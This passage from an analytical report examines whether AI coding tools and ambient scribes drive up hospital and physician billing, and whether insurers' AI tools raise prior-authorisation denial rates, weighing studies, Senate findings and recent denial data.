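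The coding rules require evidence of what staff did about an abnormal laboratory result, as well as the result itself. That evidence may be scattered through the notes or missing from them. An AI tool that proposes codes from laboratory values alone will therefore add diagnoses that did not affect the patient's care, along with ones that hospitals had missed.

### Objections to the transfusion test

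None of the three mothers had a transfusion, so they all get the same result on the insurers' test. Hospitals have good reason to object. Stack says that doctors manage many cases with iron, other medication or observation. Downes calls a transfusion "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold".

Ericson adds that doctors first treat heavy bleeding with fluids and drugs that make the womb contract, and that these drugs can indicate that staff were treating anaemia. This is less convincing, because the drugs stop the bleeding and doctors often give them as a precaution, so by Ericson's own standard their routine use should not count. She also cites the obstetricians' definition of maternal haemorrhage, which is a loss of at least a litre of blood, or any blood loss with signs of dangerously low blood volume, within 24 hours of birth. But a woman can meet that definition without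 becoming anaemic enough to need treatment.

The objection about iron doesn't defeat the test entirely, because Wennberg and colleagues compared changes over time, which doesn't require every anaemic mother to need blood. Transfusions rose far less than the diagnosis, which is good evidence against the claim that patients got sicker. But transfusions would also have stayed almost flat if hospitals had started to record genuine mild cases that they used to ignore, so the comparison provides little evidence against under-documentation.

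Length of stay would make a better test. Ericson explains that Medicare originally counted a condition as a complication if it would lengthen the stay by at least a day in at least 75% of patients. Insurers can calculate the length of every stay from their claims. If mothers with the new anaemia codes went home as early as mothers without them, insurers could argue that the diagnosis, even if correct, no longer identifies the costly patients the higher tier is meant for. Wennberg and colleagues don't report this comparison.

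The starting rates support the hospitals' case. The high-growth hospitals at first used the anaemia code about half as often as the others, as one would expect if they had been missing cases. By early 2025, however, they were using it 50% more often than the others. Under-documentation can explain this higher rate only if the other hospitals are still missing about a third of their cases, which is possible, but nobody has shown it. Comparing haemoglobin results from both groups against one fixed threshold would settle much of the question.

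The insurers' chart audit is stronger evidence against the hospitals' case. It found that fewer than 20% of one system's cases met the clinical criteria. Taken at face value, this means that most of the new diagnoses there were false, which should not happen if the system was finding illness it had previously missed.

If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of the system's mothers had a valid diagnosis of anaemia, well below the 8.2% that ordinary hospitals record. Either this system's mothers were unusually healthy, or ordinary hospitals also report many doubtful cases, or the insurer's criteria were stricter than normal practice. The last explanation is worth considering because Ericson says that insurers often accept only a transfusion as proof of treatment. An auditor using that test would count the diagnosis of the mother who had the iron drip as an error. Until the insurer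 publishes its criteria, the exact proportion of false diagnoses remains uncertain.

### Insurers' own coding in Medicare Advantage

Hospitals also accuse insurers of hypocrisy. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a plan a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted by a risk score based on the member's diagnoses, so the insurer earns more when patients look sicker. The American Hospital Association says insurers "want it both ways", with members who look sick when Medicare sets their payments and healthier when hospitals send bills. It cites investor documents from UnitedHealth, Molina and Elevance, which runs Blue Cross plans in several states.

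The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent agency that advises Congress, estimates this effect each year. Its latest estimate, in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), is that a person who would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare will score about 1.10 in a private plan in 2026, because the plan records more diagnoses. Medicare cuts the scores by 5.9%, the minimum the law requires, which leaves them about 4% too high. MedPAC projects that this will cost $22 billion in 2026. Coding intensity varies widely between plans. In 2024, it was more than 20% above traditional Medicare's at eight organisations, while 16% of members were in plans where it was below the level that the cut corrects for.

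The hospital association's August figure of $40 billion is out of date. It comes from MedPAC's work in 2025, before Medicare finished phasing in a new risk model designed to reduce the effect of differences in coding. The association also calls the whole amount upcoding, but MedPAC's estimate includes both fraudulent diagnoses and true ones that doctors in traditional Medicare had no reason to report. MedPAC says it often can't separate the causes. Hospitals object when insurers describe hospital bills in the same way.

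The industry disputes even the lower figure. The Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, says that MedPAC overstates coding intensity and that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024. The estimate does depend on the method, but there is separate evidence from individual companies.

In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations under the False Claims Act (Justice Department, *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). The government alleged that Aetna paid coders to review patients' charts for the 2015 payment year and used the results to submit extra diagnoses, but left in place earlier diagnoses that the same reviews didn't support and kept the money. It also alleged that between 2018 and 2023 Aetna submitted, or failed to withdraw, morbid obesity codes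 for people whose recorded body mass index didn't fit the diagnosis. The settlement includes no finding of liability. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports settlements of $556 million with Kaiser Permanente in January 2026 and $172 million with Cigna in 2023.

The Aetna case shows that recorded illness can rise in response to payment rules without AI, since Aetna's chart reviewers were people, but it doesn't show that a hospital's anaemia codes are accurate. The allegations also suggest checking whether hospitals' software removes unsupported codes as readily as it adds missing ones. If it only adds codes, bills will be too high on average even when every addition is correct, because old errors in the hospital's favour stay on the claims.

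### Accurate codes at old prices

MedPAC concludes that Medicare's payment rates are too high whether the extra diagnoses come from fuller records or from fraud. The same can happen with hospital bills. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 mothers, 80 have serious anaemia and cost $15,000 each to treat. The other 920, including 40 with mild anaemia, cost $12,000 each. At first the hospital codes only the serious cases. The insurer pays $15,000 for each mother in the higher tier and $12,000 for each in the lower tier, a total of $12.24 million, which is exactly what the care costs.

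The hospital then buys a tool that finds the 40 mild cases, and its staff do just enough extra monitoring, at negligible cost, to make each code valid. The insurer now pays $12.36 million, and the extra $120,000 buys almost no additional care, though every code is accurate. If those 40 mothers had each needed $3,000 of extra treatment all along, the hospital would have been losing money on them, and the same $120,000 would be fair payment. The claims would carry the same codes in both cases.

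New prices can remove the overpayment. The 120 mothers in the higher tier now cost $14,000 on average, and if the insurer pays that amount for each of them, its total falls back to $12.24 million. But private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals by contract, so the correction may take years. The new price also penalises any hospital that hasn't changed its coding. A hospital that still codes only its serious cases would receive $14,000 for patients who cost $15,000, and would have to start coding the mild cases to cover its costs.

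## What studies of AI adopters show about cause

Even if insurers are right that coding has increased more than care has, they still have to show that AI is the reason, a claim the American Hospital Association calls unsubstantiated. The best available test is to compare doctors or hospitals that adopt AI with similar ones that haven't. Researchers have done this for ambient scribes in outpatient clinics and mostly find a small rise in billing, some of which comes from extra visits. There is much less evidence on the tools that hospitals use to code inpatient stays, which insurers blame for the $942 million.

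### Why timing alone cannot show the cause

Wennberg and colleagues cite studies of 2012–2016 and 2014–2019 showing that hospital coding intensity was rising long before generative AI. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding added $14.6 billion to hospital payments in 2019, compared with earlier coding practice. Trilliant is a data firm whose main customers are hospitals.

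Level 4 visits also rose as a share of established patients' visits to doctors' offices, from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. The coding rules changed in 2021, giving less weight to the patient's history and physical exam and more to the complexity of the decisions or the time spent. That could have raised visit levels whether or not the doctor had a scribe.

A hospital that bought an AI tool in 2024 would therefore probably have billed higher codes in 2025 anyway. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers need to estimate what the hospital would have billed without it. The March 2026 brief can't provide that estimate because it doesn't record which hospitals used AI and it selects hospitals by the same growth it reports.

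Trilliant Health came a little closer to showing cause by studying six large health systems that had announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. But the analysis has no comparison group, and scribes spread quickly only in the last two of those six years. Nationally, the share of visits at level 4 alone rose by 6.5 points in five years, so much of the rise among established patients would probably have happened without scribes. Allison Oakes, the firm's research chief, said in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the systems adopted scribes at different times and that her team was looking for a "broad signal".

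Even when revenue rises right after a hospital buys an AI tool, the tool may not be the only cause. Managers who want to increase revenue might buy the tool, hire coders and train doctors to write fuller notes, all in the same year. Anyone who looks only at the purchase date would then attribute the combined effect of all three changes to the tool.

At PHTI's workshop in January 2026, insurers said coding intensity rose immediately when providers switched on AI tools. A jump on a known date would be much better evidence than two trends that rise together, but PHTI gives no names, dates or amounts. PHTI also writes that recent studies have documented higher coding after providers adopted AI scribes. Its source for this is the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, so the statement adds no independent support.

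### How researchers measure billed work

Medicare assigns each service relative value units (RVUs) for the doctor's work, the practice's running costs and malpractice insurance. It then multiplies the total by a dollar amount, the conversion factor, to get the fee. Some studies count only the units for the doctor's work. On that scale, a level 3 visit by an established patient is worth 1.30 units and a level 5 visit is worth 2.80.

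A doctor's total units can rise because the doctor sees more patients or because each visit generates more units. Higher codes affect only the units per visit, but extra procedures also raise that number.

Most of the studies below use difference-in-differences. If adopters' billing rises by 5% and other doctors' billing rises by 3% over the same months, the researchers attribute the remaining 2 points to the tool. This removes national trends and fixed differences between the groups, but not changes that affect only the adopters, such as when a doctor decides to take on more patients and signs up for a scribe to cope.

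### Billed work at one health system

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. Of these, 698 physicians adopted one of two commercial scribes. Compared with the others, adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56) and billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit (0.02 to 0.07).

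The team converted the weekly gain into dollars with Medicare's 2025 conversion factor, about $32.34:

- 1.81 RVUs a week × 52 weeks = 94.12 RVUs a year
- 94.12 RVUs × $32.34 = $3,044 a year per physician

The confidence interval runs from about $1,450 to $4,620. Medicare resets the factor every year, and each 1% change in it moves the result by about $30. A private insurer that paid 50% more than Medicare would spend about $4,570 on the same units.

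Some of this money paid for extra visits. UCSF reports that visits rose by 2.8% and total RVUs by 5.8%, so RVUs per visit rose by about 2.9%. On these figures, roughly $1,470 of the $3,044 came from extra visits and $1,570 from higher billing per visit. The direct estimate is an increase of 0.04 RVUs per visit, or 1.2 RVUs over about 29 visits a week, which would attribute two-thirds of the gain to higher billing. The estimate for visits is too imprecise to tell which split is more accurate.

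The average effect is small, at about $1.29 per visit. If each doctor added $1,570 a year, the full caseloads of about a million doctors would add up to the $1.67 billion that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association linked to outpatient coding. The comparison is rough, because the association's figure may cover three years and may include hospital fees as well as doctors' fees, but scribes in clinics are unlikely to account for most of that sum.

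However, the $3,044 figure may be too low. The percentages imply that adopters would otherwise have billed about 1.09 RVUs per visit, which is less than the work units alone for an ordinary level 3 visit. Either many visits carried little or no charge, or the team counted only work units, in which case payers spent more than $3,044 because Medicare's fee also covers the costs of running the practice.

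Holmgren and colleagues found no difference in the share of claims that insurers denied. UCSF takes this as a sign that the AI-drafted notes met insurers' standards, but the finding is weak evidence that the codes were right, because insurers usually compare a code with the patient's chart only in an audit after payment. The data also end before October 2025, when the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025, *Policy brief*).

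Physicians chose whether to use the scribe, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the data don't show. This is less of a concern because the two groups' billing moved in parallel before adoption. Holmgren and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra RVUs reflect more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

### Results from other health systems

A larger study found a similar financial effect but less evidence of higher billing codes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received an AI scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care. They had 0.49 more visits a week than they would have had without the scribe (range 0.17 to 0.81). Visits fell in both groups, but less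 among adopters.

The team then multiplied each clinician's visits at each level by the 2025 Medicare fee. Adopters brought in an extra $167 a month ($87 to $248), which includes the effects of both extra visits and any change in levels. An extra 0.49 visits a week is about 2.1 a month, so the gain comes to $79 per extra visit. Oakes uses $100 as an example price for an office visit before a higher code is applied. At that price, the extra visits alone would have brought in more than $167. Higher codes may have contributed, as Rotenstein and colleagues suggest, but extra visits could account for the whole gain.

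This study doesn't fully confirm the UCSF result, because 552 of its 1,809 adopters worked at UCSF. Everyone who received access counted as an adopter, even those who rarely used the tool. Only 32% were known to use it in at least half of their visits, and those clinicians gained about one visit a week.

Saving time doesn't always lead to more appointments. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared pilot users with a control group in mid-2024. It found that users spent 15.9% less time on notes per appointment, but their monthly number of appointments did not differ from the control group's.

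*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), an economics working paper, reports the largest effect. It studied 1,868 physicians in an academic network that gave doctors access to the Abridge scribe at different times. The network didn't tell doctors in advance when they would get access, which makes self-selection less of a problem than at UCSF. Access raised output by about 35 work RVUs per physician per month. The paper describes this as 21% of the earlier average of 226.8, but 35 is 15% of 226.8.

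The increase is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation of it. Aslim and colleagues report five to six more visits a month and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. Six extra visits, all at level 5, would add 16.8 work RVUs. Moving three existing visits from level 3 to level 5 would add another 4.5. Even under these generous assumptions, about 14 of the 35 RVUs remain unexplained. Procedures may account for the rest, but the paper doesn't report them separately. Physicians also kept the AI-generated note in only 29% of sessions, which makes a gain of 15% or more surprising.

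The paper attributes the extra complex visits to care that doctors delivered "rather than an increase in coding intensity", but it has no chart audit to support that. Elsewhere it suggests that doctors may now bill at the proper level for visits they used to undercode, which would be higher coding intensity even if the new codes were accurate. The three extra complex visits may not show any change in coding. In Trilliant's six systems, levels 4 and 5 made up 53% to 73% of established patients' visits in 2024. At those rates, five or six additional visits would normally include three or four complex ones.

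The table converts the three estimates to dollars a year at 2025 Medicare rates.

| Study | Comparison group | Extra billing per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Holmgren and colleagues | Physicians in the same system who did not adopt | $3,044 ($1,450 to $4,620) |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Clinicians at five systems without access | $2,008 ($1,040 to $2,980) |
| Aslim and colleagues | Physicians in the same network still waiting for access | About $13,600, counting work RVUs only |

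The two lower estimates deserve more weight because they are close to each other, although they include some of the same clinicians, and both have stated margins of error. The rollout studied in the working paper is better suited to finding cause and effect, but the paper's percentage and breakdown need correcting or explaining before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

A randomised trial would deal with self-selection best. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes one at the University of California, Los Angeles, which assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to usual care. Nabla cut time spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX had no clear effect. These results don't show whether physicians billed higher codes. Physicians also used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and such low use can hide an effect. If a scribe raised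 billing by 3% in the visits where it was used, the average across all visits would rise by only about 1%.

### What vendors and their customers report

Vendors and the health systems that buy from them report much larger gains. The best-known figure is $1,004 more per provider per month at McLeod Health, a system in the Carolinas that uses a scribe made by Suki. The figure comes from a KLAS Research report on three Suki customers, and PHTI attributes it to better documentation and coding.

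Bryon Frost, McLeod's chief medical information officer, gave a different account in Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains*. He said the $1,004 reflected both higher billing per visit and an 18% increase in patient volume. The figure is also net of the software's cost, so payers spent more than that. Nobody can calculate the effect of coding from this figure without knowing how much of it came from the extra patients.

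The other two systems gained less during their pilots. FMOL Health in Louisiana reported a gain of $862 a month with 35 clinicians, and also had 22% more patients. Rush University System for Health reported $178 with 125 clinicians, close to the $167 that Rotenstein and colleagues found. The report's average of $1,223 is higher than any of the three pilot results, and can be reproduced only with McLeod's figure of $2,629 from after its pilot. Weighting the pilot results by number of clinicians gives an average of about $463.

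Dai and colleagues collected more results of this kind. Riverside Health in Virginia, an Abridge customer, reported 11% more work RVUs and 14% more of the diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage risk scores. At Texas Oncology, diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. An insurer may therefore gain from a scribe in its Medicare Advantage plans, even though the scribe raises its bills elsewhere.

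Such results illustrate what can happen at a keen adopter, but they are a poor guide to the average because vendors have little reason to publicise customers whose revenue stayed flat.

### The study that would settle the matter

A small effect in the clinic studies is not evidence against a large one in hospitals, because a higher visit level adds tens of dollars to the price of a clinic visit, while one secondary diagnosis can add thousands to the price of a hospital stay.

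A decisive study of hospital coding would link claims to the date each hospital switched on its tool. Hospitals and vendors have these dates, and insurers have the claims. For example, *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cleveland Clinic began rolling out a scribe across its outpatient clinics on 10 March 2025. The paper, written partly by employees of the scribe's vendor, gives no coding results. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 4,826 used the scribe at least once. Researchers would need these usage records as well as the start date, or they would count clinicians who never opened the software as adopters.

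The comparison group should be hospitals that had not yet adopted AI scribes but whose coding intensity had been rising at the same rate. Few such hospitals remain, because nearly three-quarters of US hospitals had scribes by 2025, and those without them may be unusual. Researchers can instead use older claims to compare, for example, hospitals that started in early 2024 with those that started a year later. They should also track treatments, lengths of stay and complex stays per 1,000 members, to check whether patients had become sicker or simple cases had moved to outpatient care.

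Hannah Neprash and Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota are using nationwide Medicare claims to compare clinicians before and after their health systems adopted AI scribes. They plan to separate the effect of extra visits from that of more intensive coding. McDill (2026), writing for the university, gives December 2026 as the completion date. According to the grant description in NIHCM Foundation's *Policy Research Grants*, the study will also include data on privately insured patients. The study could show whether scribes lead to more intensive coding, but claims can't show whether the codes are accurate.

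That takes a chart audit, in which reviewers would read a random sample of charts from before and after the switch, at both adopting and comparison hospitals. They would not know a chart's hospital or date, or whether the hospital used AI. They would count both codes that the chart doesn't support and conditions that the hospital failed to code.

If codes increased sharply when hospitals adopted AI, and reviewers found fewer missed conditions but no more unsupported codes, the hospitals' explanation would be right. A sharp increase in unsupported codes would support the accusation of upcoding. If codes increased no faster at hospitals that adopted AI than at other hospitals, AI would not be the cause.

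The audit would not need a very large sample. Suppose the share of charts with an unsupported code rises from 10% to 20% at adopting hospitals and stays at 10% elsewhere. Checking about 340 charts from each set of hospitals in each period, before and after adoption, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in practice would be higher because charts from the same hospital tend to be similar.

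The main difficulty would be blinding reviewers, who may recognise an AI-written note by its style. The tool also changes the evidence they are judging, because a fuller note can support a higher code for a visit that was no different from last year's. Reviewers would therefore need evidence that the tool didn't write, such as laboratory results, drug orders and, for scribes, recordings of the visit. But the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings for only 30 days, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says some tools may not store them at all. Before the audit begins, researchers who want to use recordings will have to arrange for them to be kept.

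## Whether insurers' AI tools raise denial rates

Physicians, patients' lawyers and Senate investigators accuse insurers of using AI to refuse care. They argue that having to pay a nurse or doctor to read a chart before refusing a request limits how many requests an insurer can afford to contest. Software that finds grounds for refusal in seconds lets insurers contest more of them, and few patients appeal. Insurers say that their software mostly speeds up approvals and that a clinician reviews every denial made on clinical grounds.

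The evidence is mixed on whether insurers' AI tools raise denial rates. The share of requests that Medicare Advantage plans deny has barely changed since 2022. One large insurer began denying far more nursing and rehabilitation stays while it was automating its reviews, but the public evidence doesn't show that software caused the increase.

### The critics' case

In early 2025, the American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for physicians, wrote in *Physicians concerned AI increases prior authorization denials* that insurers' tools decide requests with "little or no human review". It added that critics had alleged that the tools produced denial rates up to 16 times higher than is typical. AJMC, a managed care journal, repeated the figure.

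The same number appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), but there it compares denial rates by type of care and doesn't measure the effect of AI. Humana denied requests for care after a hospital stay at more than 16 times the rate at which it denied requests of all kinds. The Senate staff wrote that their evidence didn't show how much Humana used automation to deny requests.

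In class actions that were still in the courts in May 2026, according to KFF, patients' lawyers make the narrower claim that insurers used algorithms to deny care without assessing the individual patient, and kept the algorithms secret.

The critics' best evidence of a motive is an internal CVS presentation from October 2022, which the subcommittee obtained. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of hospital and other inpatient stays would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of such stays had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,100 each. These figures suggest that CVS had much more to gain from software that supports denials than from software that speeds up approvals, but they don't show what the software did.

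### The insurers' case

UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, told the Senate investigators that their automation could approve a request but not refuse one, and that anything it didn't approve went to a person. The NAIC survey of state-regulated insurers fits this account, since far more companies were using or considering AI to approve requests than to deny them.

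In June 2025, about 60 insurers publicly pledged to improve prior authorisation. Henry's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* lists UnitedHealthcare, Aetna, Cigna, Humana, Elevance and the Blue Cross Blue Shield plans among them. They promised to require approval for fewer services from January 2026 and, by 2027, to answer at least 80% of electronic requests in real time, provided the paperwork was complete.

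The insurers also said that medical professionals would continue to review requests refused for clinical reasons. Word & Brown's *Doctors Skeptical of Insurers’ Pledges to Rein in Prior Authorization* points out that they didn't promise a reviewer from the treating doctor's own specialty. In April 2026 the insurers reported that they had dropped 11% of prior authorisations, or 6.5 million.

AI could also reduce denials. PHTI describes a pilot in which Cleveland Clinic used a tool from Optum Rx, part of UnitedHealth Group, to check drug requests. The partners reported 68% fewer denials for missing information. Such denials have little to do with whether the patient needs the drug, so a tool that catches missing information early can lower the denial rate even if the insurer's medical standards stay the same.

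UnitedHealthcare said in May 2026 that only 2% of its medical services need insurer approval and that it approves around 92% of requests. The 92% figure is a poor guide for people in its Medicare Advantage plans, where it denied 17% of standard requests in 2025, according to data it had to publish. It also denied 11% in Medicaid and 21% in its marketplace plans. The 92% may still be right if it includes employer plans or drugs, where denials could be rarer.

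### What the latest denial rates count

A 2024 federal rule made many insurers publish their prior authorisation figures for the first time by the end of March 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large insurers. The table shows them alongside two older series. The figures for marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, cover only states that use the federal marketplace.

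| What the rate counts | Year | Share denied |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage requests, denied in full or in part | 2024 | 7.7% |
| Medicare Advantage standard requests, largest insurers | 2025 | 12% |
| Medicaid managed care standard requests, largest insurers | 2025 | 14% |
| Marketplace standard requests, largest insurers | 2025 | 18% |
| Marketplace claims from in-network providers | 2024 | 19% |
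| Requests in private employers' self-funded plans | – | No public data |

Standard requests are the non-urgent ones, and the 2025 figures leave out prescription drugs. Claims can be denied for reasons such as a duplicate bill, so the claims figure doesn't measure how often insurers refuse treatment. The 2024 rate of 19% ties with 2023 as the highest since 2015, up from a low of 14% in 2018, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. The gap at the bottom of the table matters most because so many workers are in self-funded plans.

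Most of the rise in Medicare Advantage denial rates, from 7.7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, could come from a change in how KFF calculated them. The 2024 figure, from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), is all denials divided by all requests. For 2025, insurers only had to publish percentages, so KFF averaged those, weighted by enrolment. This gives insurers that receive few requests per member more weight than the 2024 method did, and those insurers tend to deny a larger share of requests.

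In 2024, UnitedHealthcare received 1.0 request per member and denied 12.8% of requests, while Elevance received 3.0 per member and denied 4.2%. If the two insurers had equal numbers of members, they would together have denied 6.4% of requests, but weighting their denial rates by enrolment would give 8.5%.

The same figures show how little a denial rate reveals about a member's chance of a refusal:

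| Insurer, 2024 | Requests per member | Share denied | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.0 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 12.8 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 12.6 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 35.7 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate was three times Elevance's, but their members received almost the same number of denials. Centene is the outlier. Denial rates partly reflect how many routine services each insurer chose to review, so ranking insurers by denial rate does not isolate the effect of AI.

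Traditional Medicare is an even clearer case, because it denied 28.8% of requests in 2023 and 22.9% in 2024, before it began its own trial of AI in prior authorisation. It requires prior approval only for a short list of services, several of which it chose because their use had grown suspiciously fast.

Medicare Advantage denial rates did not rise steadily as AI spread. Plans denied 7.4% of requests in 2022, 6.4% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024. This is decent evidence that AI has not raised denial rates generally. It is much weaker evidence about particular kinds of care, because a sharp rise in a small category would barely change the overall rate.

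### The Senate report on post-acute care

The subcommittee's majority staff looked for such a rise. They obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, along with unpublished denial rates for 2019 to 2022. The rates cover post-acute care, which patients receive in a facility after leaving hospital. Long-term care hospitals take the sickest patients, inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for instance after a stroke, and skilled nursing facilities provide less intensive care. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, so insurers save a lot of money when they refuse such care.

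UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in its Medicare Advantage plans in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Public data did not show this increase because they gave only the denial rate for all types of request combined, which rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

The staff published request counts and rates for each type of facility, which makes it possible to check whether the insurers were simply receiving more requests for the types they deny most:

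| Insurer | Denied, 2019 | Denied, 2022 | 2022 rate if each facility type had kept its 2019 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 8.7% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Humana | 20.7% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| CVS | 24.1% | 25.9% | 23.4% |

The mix of facilities explains none of the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denial rate. The insurer denied about 46,000 more requests in 2022 than it would have at its 2019 rates. Humana's overall increase comes entirely from the mix, because it received fewer requests for skilled nursing, which it rarely refuses. CVS's rate barely changed. UnitedHealthcare had been unusually lenient, and its rate rose to slightly below those of the other two, its main competitors. The extra denials may still have been wrong, but there is less need to explain them by something unique to UnitedHealthcare's software.

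### How far the documents tie the rise to automation

In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that identified requests it could approve automatically and set the rest aside for staff. Minutes from that April record faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning a higher denial rate. The company attributed the increase to staff finding contrary evidence that the original review had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the next month. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials but denied requests more often when they used the technology.

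This is the most direct evidence that an insurer's tool raised denials, and it comes from the insurer. But the quoted part of the minutes doesn't include the size of the increase or the type of care, and the staff don't show that the model handled the nursing and rehabilitation requests behind the surge. If the company's explanation is right, the extra denials followed its coverage rules, but the staff had no independent chart review to test that.

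Another possible cause is naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care and has the same parent company as UnitedHealthcare. It took over these requests during 2021 and brought an algorithm called nH Predict, which forecasts how much care a patient will need. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, naviHealth's first full year handling the requests. UnitedHealthcare told the staff that nH Predict didn't decide who could enter a facility, but according to press reports, naviHealth did use it for admissions.

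The surge only partly matches the timing of the handover, because the skilled nursing denial rate had already tripled to 4.1% in 2020, before the handover took place. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, and its skilled nursing denial rate fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. naviHealth also brought its own staff, questions and request forms along with its algorithm, so even if the handover caused the surge, the software may not have been the cause.

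Humana's documents suggest that human reviewers drove the rise in its denial rate for long-term care hospitals, which increased by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The rise followed training sessions that told reviewers how expensive these hospitals were and how to explain a denial. The investigating staff found no evidence that predictive software caused it. The 54% figure also exaggerates the change, because Humana had relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic. Its denial rate was 57.3% in 2019, 39.9% in 2020 and 61.4% in 2022, so about four-fifths of the rise was a return to the 2019 level.

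An insurer can factor cost into a tool even if the tool can only approve requests, as CVS did. In 2019 it tested a model with two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests for inpatient stays. With the cautious setting, the model approved requests that CVS staff would have denied in 1.5% of all cases, and would have saved a net $3.6 million. With the generous setting, that share rose to 2.1%, and the model would have lost more than $400,000. The company leaned towards the cautious setting. One presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage requests for inpatient stays, but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care.

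Nearly every post-acute request would therefore still have gone to a human reviewer. CVS didn't use the model for real decisions until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing, so it can't have caused any of the denials in the Senate data.

CVS also shows how the number of refusals can grow while the denial rate stays stable. Between 2019 and 2022 its post-acute requests rose by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%. Its denials rose by about 70%, or roughly a fifth more per member. Automation could contribute to this without changing any decisions, because cheaper reviews let an insurer review more requests. In March 2022 CVS shelved a plan to reduce the number of prior authorisations because the change would have lost it too much in savings.

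### What has happened since

The federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) returned to the subject in June 2026 with data from 19 insurers for June 2024. Its report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, confirms that the biggest insurers still denied requests more often than most of their peers. The table compares the 2024 rates, as MedCity News (2026) reported them, with those in the Senate report.

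| Insurer | Long-term care hospitals, 2022 | June 2024 | Inpatient rehabilitation, 2022 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 83.7% | 71% | 71.4% | 66% |
| Humana | 61.4% | 72% | 51.3% | 54% |
| CVS | 72.5% | 80% | 48.1% | 51% |
| Other insurers | – | 42% | – | 41% |

The rates fell at UnitedHealthcare, where the case against automation is strongest, and rose at the other two insurers, but one month is a weak basis for comparison with a full year. New rules had also taken effect in January 2024 that bar Medicare Advantage plans from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare does.

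The 19 insurers together denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). For these requests, the inspector general also recorded who handled each one. The American Hospital Association reports that naviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14% of those, while insurers that did the work themselves denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%.

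These public figures come closest to separating decisions by the system that produced them, and they show a modest difference. If naviHealth had denied 11%, the overall rate would have been about 10.5% instead of 12%. The contractors may also have handled different patients under different plan rules. The name "naviHealth" identifies a company, not an algorithm, and insurers that review requests themselves may also use AI.

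Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have since written to all three insurers about the findings, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Blumenthal's office. CMS, the Medicare agency, is collecting data by type of service in a voluntary pilot and expects to make reporting compulsory in 2027. KFF thinks the data will take several years to become available.

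### What physicians report

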